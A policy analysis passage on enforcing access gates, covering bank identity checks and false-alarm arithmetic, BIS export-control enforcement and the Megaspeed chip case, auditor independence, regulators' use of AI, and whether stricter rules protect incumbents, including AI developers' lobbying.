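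The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, says that Monzo's controls did not keep pace with its growth from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to more than 5.8 million in 2022. From August 2020, a requirement barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Jones (2025) reports in *FCA fines Monzo £21m for failings in financial crime controls* that the bank repeatedly breached this requirement until June 2022, signing up more than 34,000 high-risk customers.

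The bank was fined for weak controls, and "high-risk" customers are not necessarily criminals, so we can't tell from the case how many of them did anything wrong. The case does show that punishment can be slow, since the penalty came in July 2025, three years after the last breach. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA fines Monzo £21 million for failings in anti-money laundering systems* (2025) says a 30% discount for settling early cut the fine from £30.1 million to £21.1 million. Even if the whole fine is attributed to the high-risk customers, it comes to about £620 per customer. Fines may not deter banks much. The research that Nazzari and Reuter reviewed suggests that large penalties have, if anything, slightly raised banks' share prices.

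The FCA fined Monzo for failings that all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A customer using AI could easily invent a believable address, so a bank that only learns to reject implausible ones will catch only careless applicants.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a bank that carries out its checks faithfully has a problem with numbers. Suppose 10 million people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A check catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which sounds impressive. It produces:

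- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 true alarms
- 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 false alarms

Only about one flagged person in 112 is dangerous. At half an hour each, reviewing the false alarms would take one employee about 50,000 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work. Ten reviewers at a bank could finish in a year only if they spent about ten minutes on each case, and in their hurry they would clear some of the 900 dangerous people by mistake. The two founders with the security-testing business, who have done nothing wrong, could easily be among the people waiting for an answer.

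False alarms outnumber real ones because dangerous people are so rare. If one applicant in 10,000 is dangerous, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless applicant in 11,000 for half its alarms to be real. If 1% of applicants were dangerous, the original check would produce 90,000 true alarms and 99,000 false ones, so nearly half would be real. This favours using strict checks where there are few applicants and a larger share of them are dangerous. Few people apply for an AI model that can break into computer systems, and the share who would misuse it is probably higher than the share of bank customers who launder money.

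A gatekeeper can also run a second check on the people it has flagged. If that check is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, 810 dangerous applicants and about 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged. Reviewing them takes about 900 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. But 190 dangerous applicants now get through instead of 100. To make independent mistakes, the second check has to look at something different. Reading the chip in a passport after comparing a photograph makes sense, but running two similar programs on the same photograph will mostly repeat the same mistakes.

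### Ten tries at the same gate

The calculation so far gives each applicant one attempt. If a check misses 10% of dangerous attempts, someone who tries once has a 10% chance of getting through. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

To bring the chance of getting through in ten attempts back down to 10%, the miss rate *m* must satisfy 1 − (1 − *m*)¹⁰ = 0.10, which gives *m* ≈ 0.0105, or about 1%. When applicants can try ten times as often, the check must therefore miss about a tenth as often to keep the same number of them out. If they can try a hundred times, it can miss only about one attempt in a thousand.

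In the second shell-company experiment, about 10% of approaches produced an offer without identification, so a customer who wrote to ten providers would have had roughly a 65% chance of getting at least one such offer. Writing ten different emails was never hard, and AI now makes it much easier to try repeatedly to pass checks that require paperwork too.

The 65% figure applies only if each attempt is independent, and often it is not. If a forged passport has a flaw that a scanner always detects, showing it ten times is no better than showing it once. Gatekeepers can also link attempts by noticing that a new applicant has the same face, phone or payment card as someone they turned away. Suppose each refusal gives the gatekeeper a 50% chance of recognising that person in every later attempt. The chance of getting through in ten tries then falls from 65% to about 18%, even though the check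 is no better at spotting forgeries.

So a gatekeeper may gain more from recognizing applicants it has already refused than from examining each new one harder. Linking a new application to an earlier refusal works best when it relies on something difficult to replace, such as a passport. It also works much better within one company than across several, since banks often don't tell each other whom they have refused, and privacy law limits what they may share. If they shared more, every other bank might also turn away a harmless person whom one bank had flagged by mistake.

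### What AI has changed so far

The clearest official evidence that AI helps people pass identity checks comes from hiring. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Koreans seeking remote jobs under false identities had used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews. That June the US Justice Department described a scheme that allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. According to the prosecutors, the workers relied on stolen identities and on helpers in the United States who formed shell companies and kept the employers' laptops at home. AI may make such a scheme easier to run, but face-swapping does not explain most of this one, and an employer that caught every altered face would still have to deal with the helpers.

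Reports of identity theft in the US rose between 2023 and 2024, as generative AI spread, but stayed below their 2021 peak. The Federal Trade Commission received about 1.4 million reports in 2021, when criminals were targeting pandemic benefits, about 1.0 million in 2023 and about 1.1 million in 2024. These figures come largely from victims, so they leave out people who never noticed the theft and are a poor guide to invented identities, which have no victim to complain. They also do not separate thefts that used AI from those that didn't. Companies that sell fraud detection often report much steeper increases, but they have an interest in alarming their customers and usually count attempts, most of which may fail.

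Good evidence on detection is scarcer. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised its digital identity guidelines to include defences against forged video and images. The revision shows that officials take the threat seriously, but not how well the defences work. A published catch rate would show that only if the seller also disclosed how often the software rejects real people. A detector that caught every fake but rejected 1% of genuine faces would turn away about 100,000 of 10 million honest applicants.

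## Do the agencies have the staff, money and powers to enforce?

Private firms carry out most of the checks, and many do it badly unless public agencies make them do it properly. To do that, agencies need staff, money, information, legal authority and speed. A shortage of any one can waste the others. An investigator with a generous budget still can't enter a data centre in Malaysia unless the Malaysian government allows it, and a complete case file is of little use if it is ready five years after the chips arrived.

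### Six agencies compared

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. Its staffing figure below comes from GAO, and its budget figure comes from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The other figures are rounded and mostly date from 2024 and 2025, so they give only a rough idea of each agency's current size.

| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget | Task |
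|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (US) | 585 funded positions (2024) | $235 million (2026) | Licenses exports and investigates violations |
| FinCEN (US) | About 300 | $190 million | Administers anti-money-laundering rules and collects banks' reports |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Probably a few dozen | About $10 million, set aside for its predecessor in 2024 | Tests frontier models that developers offer voluntarily |
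| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 | €46.5 million to set it up | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Anti-Money Laundering Authority (EU) | About 430 planned | Still growing; supervised firms will pay much of it | Will supervise about 40 high-risk financial groups directly from 2028 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | Tests frontier models and studies safeguards |

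The agencies' legal powers do not match their resources. The British institute is well funded for its size but has no statutory power to demand a model from a developer. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but its staff is small and some of them work on promoting AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation appears to have the least money of the six, although the SAFE AI Act would make it one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world.

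FinCEN has few staff for the amount of information it receives. Banks and other firms sent it about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 15,000 per employee. FinCEN's staff don't have to read them all, because police and prosecutors search them too, but many reports are probably never read by a person.

The agencies are also funded differently. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) charges fees to the firms it regulates, so it can raise more money when its work grows. Congress funds BIS and forbids it to charge for licence applications, so a new licensing rule adds to its work but not its income.

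### More cases than agents

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its agents had more leads than they could handle. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) lists $122 million and 299 positions for the enforcement unit in fiscal year 2026, including 25 officials stationed overseas. The administration asked Congress to raise this to $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas for the fiscal year that began in October.

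Independent evidence supports the agency head's account of a heavy workload, though he has a reason to describe his agency as overworked when asking for money. It is less clear that BIS could absorb the staff increase he wants. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that the enforcement side gained 76 positions over the twelve years GAO examined, reaching 247. The new request would add 370 in a single year. GAO also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

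The licensing side gained one position in those twelve years, for a total of 218. It now has to handle applications from data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and applications to ship advanced chips to five more countries. The data centres' deadline is in February 2027, and BIS may have no new staff by then. Congress has not passed the 2027 budget, and a stopgap law holds spending largely at 2026 levels until December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

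BIS can write a rule much faster than it can hire the people to enforce it. The Commerce Department issued the 132-page remote-access rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### How BIS checks a chip after shipment

A licence depends on the buyer's promise about where the goods will go and who will use them. To test that promise, BIS carries out post-shipment verifications, a type of end-use check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, describes five steps:

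1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment and asks a supervisor to approve a check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence. For AI servers, that could mean comparing serial numbers with the invoice.
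4. The specialist files the results and recommends a rating, which a supervisor confirms. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" that something looks wrong, and "unverified" that the officer could not complete the check.
5. After either of the two bad ratings, the specialist puts the company on a watch list. An unfavourable rating should also open an investigative lead.

The second step often warns a company that an inspector is coming, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. But BIS has no police powers abroad and can hardly arrive unannounced in a country whose government objects. Its main leverage is over future trade. Since October 2022, a company whose government blocks a check for long enough can be put on a list that restricts what it may buy from America. This threat may partly explain why BIS verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal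 year 2022 to 238 the year after.

Those numbers come from a second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which concerns exports to China. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments for verification out of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or one in about 14,600. Most American exports to China are harmless goods that nobody needs to inspect, so the low rate is less troubling than it sounds. It is more troubling that BIS left 99 of the 642 checks open for months or years, and had never carried out 23 of them. Managers learned this from the auditors. In 13 other cases, specialists had a bad result but did not put the Chinese company on the watch list.

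The Russia audit found similar gaps. Specialists sifted millions of shipping records by hand, often in spreadsheets, because BIS's software could not combine data from different systems or flag risky shipments. One specialist reviewed the previous twelve months of records and another the previous five years. Officers could not complete 94 of the 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and in one of those cases BIS took 706 days to add a name to the watch list. BIS opened 290 cases connected with Russia and Belarus in the period. A case usually takes four to five years, and BIS had closed seven, too few for the auditors to judge how well it prosecutes violators.

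Both audits mostly cover years before the recent budget increases, and neither examined AI data centres in Southeast Asia. But the specialists who search for diverted chips use the same software.

Targeting matters more than the total number of inspections, because large-scale smuggling takes many shipments. If BIS picked shipments at the average rate of one in 14,600, a smuggler who sent twenty would have about a 0.1% chance of facing even one inspection. If good data let BIS narrow its search until it inspected 5% of a smaller group that included his, the chance would be

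1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Repeated attempts help a fraudster who needs to pass an identity check only once. But a smuggler has to get every shipment through, so each one gives inspectors another chance to catch the smuggler, if they can recognise a diverted shipment.

### What is known about Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose ties to Nvidia's chief executive preceded the November chip rule, shows how far investigators can get in tracing chips. Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and built data centres in Southeast Asia for customers including Alibaba. Renting chips there to a Chinese company was generally considered legal at the time, but investigators wanted to know whether some of the chips had been sent on to China.

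The official account is a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected one of the company's sites with Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed, although it has charged seventeen people in six other chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office.

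On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the reason given in the rule is a "significant risk" of diversion, with no claim that any diversion took place.

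The rest is allegation, and the government has not published evidence that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Nvidia says it investigated the shipments in 2025 and debunked the claims, and Megaspeed says inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found nothing, according to RedState's *Commerce Paused Its Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026). Alibaba denies that its Singapore subsidiary, one of the seven companies, ever diverted restricted chips. Some American officials believe that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, but MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that others disagree about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. China calls the accusation groundless.

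Nvidia's influence on the investigation is also in dispute. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 to ask for a meeting, citing Kessler's permission. The agents refused. The exchange alarmed some investigators, particularly because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a potential subject. Kessler told the agents to follow the regulations. Commerce later paused its own investigation at the Justice Department's request. The Times did not establish that Nvidia caused the pause, and a criminal prosecutor might have asked for one anyway. House Democrats are now investigating.

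### What the case shows about detection

BIS noticed Megaspeed. A new company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips is conspicuous in trade data.

Proving where the chips went is much harder. An inspector sees only what is in the building on the day of the visit, and the owner can move the servers a week later. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, so some chips evidently get past the controls.

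Chinese companies could also be using the chips heavily without inspectors finding anything wrong. If Alibaba trained a model remotely on servers in Malaysia, an inspector would still find every server in its rack.

Technology could help agencies check where chips are. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, as Lau and colleagues report. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The Chinese mainland is about twice that far. The test could run every day without a site visit, but it would not reveal who was using the chip.

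*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through a Malaysian company, which pledged its entire business as security. The loan suggests who had an interest in the servers, though it is not evidence of smuggling. An export agency that checks only shipping records, and not financial ones, would miss it.

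### Outside auditors

Governments that lack skilled staff can require companies to hire outside experts. The White House accord does this for AI developers, and two of the three main bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations. This approach is attractive partly because private auditors can compete on pay more easily than government departments can. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, while a leading AI company may pay a good researcher several times that.

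An auditor who depends on a company for work may go easy on it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on pollution audits. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

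AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let a regulator assign auditors at random. Random assignment will be difficult while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, and some of those already work with the developers or hope to. Judging whether a model is dangerous is also less precise than measuring smoke, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch.

Governments must also check the auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, well above that of BIS. A similar board to inspect the auditors of a few AI developers would cost far less, but it would need people who could repeat a test and recognise a bad one. Using outside auditors can therefore reduce the number of experts a government needs, but the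 government would still need some of its own.

Megaspeed's defence illustrates the problem, because one of the inspectors it cites is Nvidia, which sold the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had really known its client.

### Regulators with AI agents

Regulators can also use AI to do some of their work. Britain's Treasury has decided that the FCA will supervise lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents for money laundering, which roughly two dozen professional bodies do now. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that this would add about 60,000 firms to the roughly 35,500 whose conduct the FCA already regulates. The FCA plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort the information firms send it. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, says it is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale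 markets, which produce a billion rows of data a day. These are mostly plans, and the FCA has not yet shown how often the agents are right.

Suppose a proper review of one firm takes one person a day. Reviewing all 60,000 firms would take about 270 people working for a year. If software ranked the firms by risk and staff reviewed only the riskiest 3,000, about 14 people could do it, but no one would review the other 57,000.

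The regulator can limit this risk by reviewing some low-ranked firms at random. Checking 570 of them would take one person a little over two and a half years. If staff found no serious failings, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.5% of the unexamined group, or about 300 firms, had such failings. If they found several, they would know that the software was missing something. Without the random reviews, an AI system that overlooked a whole type of fraud could appear to work perfectly, because staff would examine only the firms it had picked.

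Staff must also review the cases AI flags, because most alarms are false when wrongdoing is rare. A firm that loses its authorisation should be able to get an explanation from a person who understands the decision.

AI might help BIS more than the FCA, because BIS specialists still search shipping records by hand. But an AI agent could not reliably find patterns across records that sit in separate systems and omit much of the evidence. In the Russia audit, 111 of the 157 checks auditors examined lacked supporting documents in the main system. BIS plans to replace its software, and would have to do so before AI could help much.

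### Eighteen months to prepare

Most duties in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after enactment. Commerce took 17 months to go from inspecting Megaspeed to blacklisting it, with agents and a legal procedure already in place. A new AI regulator would first have to find evaluators and get them security clearances.

The 18-month delay helps only if the money arrives early. If Congress passed the act in March 2027 without funding it, the regulator might have to wait for the budget year that begins in October. Another stopgap funding law could then delay it further, because such laws usually bar agencies from starting new programmes. The regulator could easily lose half of the 18 months before hiring anyone. Congress could avoid this by including money in the act itself, or by letting an existing agency begin recruitment before the duties take effect.

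Slow enforcement also weakens rules already in force. If a data centre breaks the remote-access rule in 2027 and the case takes the usual four to five years, BIS will close it in 2031 or 2032. By then the chips will be old and the Chinese customer will have trained its model long before. Heavy fines can still deter an established company that expects to be in business when the case closes, but they are less of a deterrent to a shell company that its owners can abandon before then.

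### Lack of means, or choice?

Budgets are political decisions, so a staff shortage can reflect weak political will. In 2025 the administration requested $303 million for BIS, which was unusual at a time of steep cuts elsewhere, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $211 million, only $20 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS received $235 million. The 2026 request was for $450 million, and the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide all of it. The White House has therefore been more willing than Congress to fund export enforcement, though Congress's resistance may be fading.

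Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). This is plausible given that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Kessler lists a single settlement of $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials. But an agency that has to cover its costs through fines will prefer to pursue large, solvent companies with good records. Two people who use AI to run a smuggling business through shell companies would take months to find and might be unable to pay a fine.

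More money would fix only some of the problems the auditors found. The inspector general attributed the unfinished checks in China mainly to poor supervision, and a 2020 audit had already criticised BIS for leaving checks open for years. Supervisors also blamed some of the failings in the Russia audit on staff turnover and heavy workloads. More staff would help with those failings, but managers would still have to notice when checks are not done.

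The clearest evidence that the government is choosing not to enforce comes from steps that need little staff or money. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List without a conviction, or even proof of a violation. Other agencies had reportedly proposed listing Megaspeed earlier, and Commerce did not act. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* says that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

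The need to keep a suspect from learning about an investigation, for example, can justify delaying a listing, but that hardly applies to Megaspeed, whose chief executive had already answered agents' questions in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, which may have made a listing seem less urgent, but Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers. Commerce acted only after the scandal became public and Bessent complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the list.

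More agents would probably find more companies like Megaspeed, and better software would help them trace the chips. But officials would still have to decide whether to blacklist a company when doing so might upset a trade truce.

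## Do tighter gates protect incumbents?

A well-enforced rule can still harm the public if its main effect is to keep new firms out of a market. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this is often the purpose, because established firms seek regulation to protect themselves from competition. A rule can also protect them unintentionally, because compliance costs take up a larger share of a small firm's income.

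### Why an industry might ask for regulation

Stigler made the argument famous in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the rules mainly serve its interests. He reasoned that an industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter rather than simply demand cash from the government, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

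Established firms can also use regulation against a competing industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The only sensible explanation for the difference is that a truck running between two stations competes with the railway, since a heavy truck does the same damage to a road in either case. Details like this are better evidence of an industry's influence than its general statements about safety.

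Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. His evidence was weaker than his thesis. He expected large, urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier than others, and tested this on eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, but admitted that the results were "not robust". Fifty years later, an admirer of the article wrote in ProMarket that Stigler "overclaims". Stigler also found that regulation sometimes favours small firms, because their political influence exceeds their share of the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

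The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, in which a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines work may save lives, but large companies can afford the trials much more easily than small ones.

### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

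Suppose a new rule costs every firm in an industry $2 million a year for lawyers, audits and record-keeping. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $10 billion. The small firm will lose money unless its profit margin was at least 20% before the rule. If it closes and the large firm picks up its customers, the large firm needs a 20% margin on those sales to recover its own $2 million. At that margin, it comes out ahead if two such firms close, even if it opposed the rule.

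Whether a gate protects incumbents depends on how large its cost is and whether that cost is fixed. A simple company's first ownership report cost about $82, which would hardly protect anyone from competition, although the Treasury abolished the reports in the name of small business. A fixed cost favors large firms because they can spread it over more sales. A tax of a few cents on each packet of cigarettes rises with sales, so it gives a large manufacturer no such advantage.

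Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) built a model of this mechanism that predicts large firms will lobby for stricter rules when the rules mainly raise fixed costs. They then trained a program to classify more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or looser regulation. In an article on the results, they report that firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to favour stricter regulation than firms at the 25th. They give the example of a 2009 tobacco law that critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, and smaller cigarette makers fought it.

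Large firms might instead support rules to improve their reputation, to signal quality or to influence the details. Macedoni and Weinberger tested these explanations, and none accounted for the effect of size. But their evidence is a correlation among firms that lobby. They also found that, among firms of similar size, those with a lot of expensive equipment tend to oppose regulation, presumably because they would have to modify that equipment.

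Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023) examined significant American regulations from 1970 to 2018 and found that higher compliance costs reduced sales, employment and profitability at small firms but increased them at large ones.

However, small firms do not always bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* measured the share of each firm's wages that paid for compliance work. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, 47% above the smallest firms and 18% above the largest. It was also about a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, whereas a purely fixed cost would take up a larger share at small firms. One likely reason is that many rules exempt small firms. The figures also omit businesses that never opened because they could not afford to comply, and payments to outside lawyers and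 accountants, whom a two-person firm is especially likely to need. A research brief by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cites surveys that put these payments below 10% of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing, but those are industry averages and may not hold for very small firms.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Economists have studied these effects most closely for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host content, and many of these vendors collect personal data. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They used a connection that made their visits appear to come from France.

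A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. Concentration among vendors had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The vendor market was therefore still far from a monopoly overall, though some of its segments were already highly concentrated. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, and excluding them, the index fell slightly. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

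Compliance costs may not explain this. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that websites kept the large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or seemed less of a legal risk. So a small vendor could have followed every rule at a price it could afford and still lost customers.

By the end of 2018 the index was back at 146, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The disruption may have been temporary, or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national data-protection authorities said they lacked resources. If weak enforcement explains the recovery, stricter enforcement would have helped Google for longer. The researchers warn against attributing the later changes to the law alone, because the industry was changing quickly anyway.

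*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects on phone apps. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The apps launched afterwards had more users on average, as one would expect if only the more promising ones were worth building.

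Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, had no similar drop. This makes it hard to blame the GDPR for the loss of a third of all apps, and Google's changes may also explain some of the fall in new apps. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Google's clean-up doesn't explain those answers, so the law probably deterred some developers but had a much smaller effect than the headline figures suggest.

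Most other research has similar findings. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that profits fell by 8% on average at firms exposed to the GDPR, and by nearly twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were hardly affected. Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* and concluded that the law had reduced start-up activity and increased concentration in return for modest gains in privacy. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, agrees that most studies found harm to firms, but stresses how hard it is to find a comparison group that the law did not affect. However, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies up to 2020, with a stronger effect on large ones, though little of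 this lasted. So a rule can hurt incumbents if their business depends on what the rule restricts.

Large companies also cite the burden on small ones when they want a rule relaxed. MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025) reports on Amazon-sponsored research that found the law had cut smaller firms' profits. The finding may well be right, but Amazon must also comply with the GDPR and would presumably benefit if the EU relaxed it.

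### Professional licences and small banks

Professional licences are the clearest example of a gate that limits competition. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) compared workers on either side of state borders where only one of the two states required a licence. Licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

Having fewer workers could still be worthwhile if the remaining ones were better. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) estimated that customers were willing to pay more for a licensed worker, which offset 80% of the rise in prices. If a licence added $10 to a bill, customers valued the improvement at about $8. Overall, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from the occupation by 12%. These estimates cover occupations that some states license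 and others don't, so we can learn little from them about surgeons, whom every state licenses.

Workers bore 70% of that loss, which fits poorly with Stigler's theory. Higher wages offset only 60% of the burden licensing placed on them. The likely winners are people already practising when the law came in, especially if it exempted them from the new training. Anyone who joined later had to study for months or years to get the higher wage.

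Anti-money-laundering duties cost small banks proportionally more too, though the evidence is thinner. In a 2020 GAO study of eleven banks, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, and a difference of one or two percentage points would not by itself close many banks. But these duties come on top of others. Peltzman blames the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation in 2010, for driving out many smaller banks. The number of American banks had already been falling for decades, so it is hard to tell how many the law closed.

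### What AI developers have asked for

Smaller AI laboratories complain mainly about the White House's unpublished framework for early government access to models, which officials presented to leading companies in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said that only a handful of companies were in the room and that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A laboratory that was not invited therefore can't tell whether the framework will cover its next model.

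Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which would spare their makers a review. Some observers think this will help them catch up, but some in the industry fear that customers will choose closed models because these seem "government-approved". Something similar happened to small advertising vendors in 2018, when cautious websites kept the vendors they trusted. The fear is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that customers are switching.

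The framework also burdens the large developers. They may have to wait up to 30 days to release a model, and the reported terms would limit their own employees' access to it in the meantime. If open-weight models are about three months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a month's wait uses up a third of the lead. The secrecy may therefore harm small laboratories more than the review does.

The large developers have lobbied both for and against stricter rules. OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill qualified support, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that California adopted. That year OpenAI's president,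 Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules.

R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* uses the fixed-cost argument to explain why technology companies call for AI regulation. The institute generally favours lighter regulation. Its explanation fits some proposals better than others. A licence required of every developer would burden small rivals most. SB 1047 would have exempted those rivals, so large developers would have borne all of the cost without any reduction in competition. The fixed-cost argument therefore predicts that they would oppose the bill, as they did.

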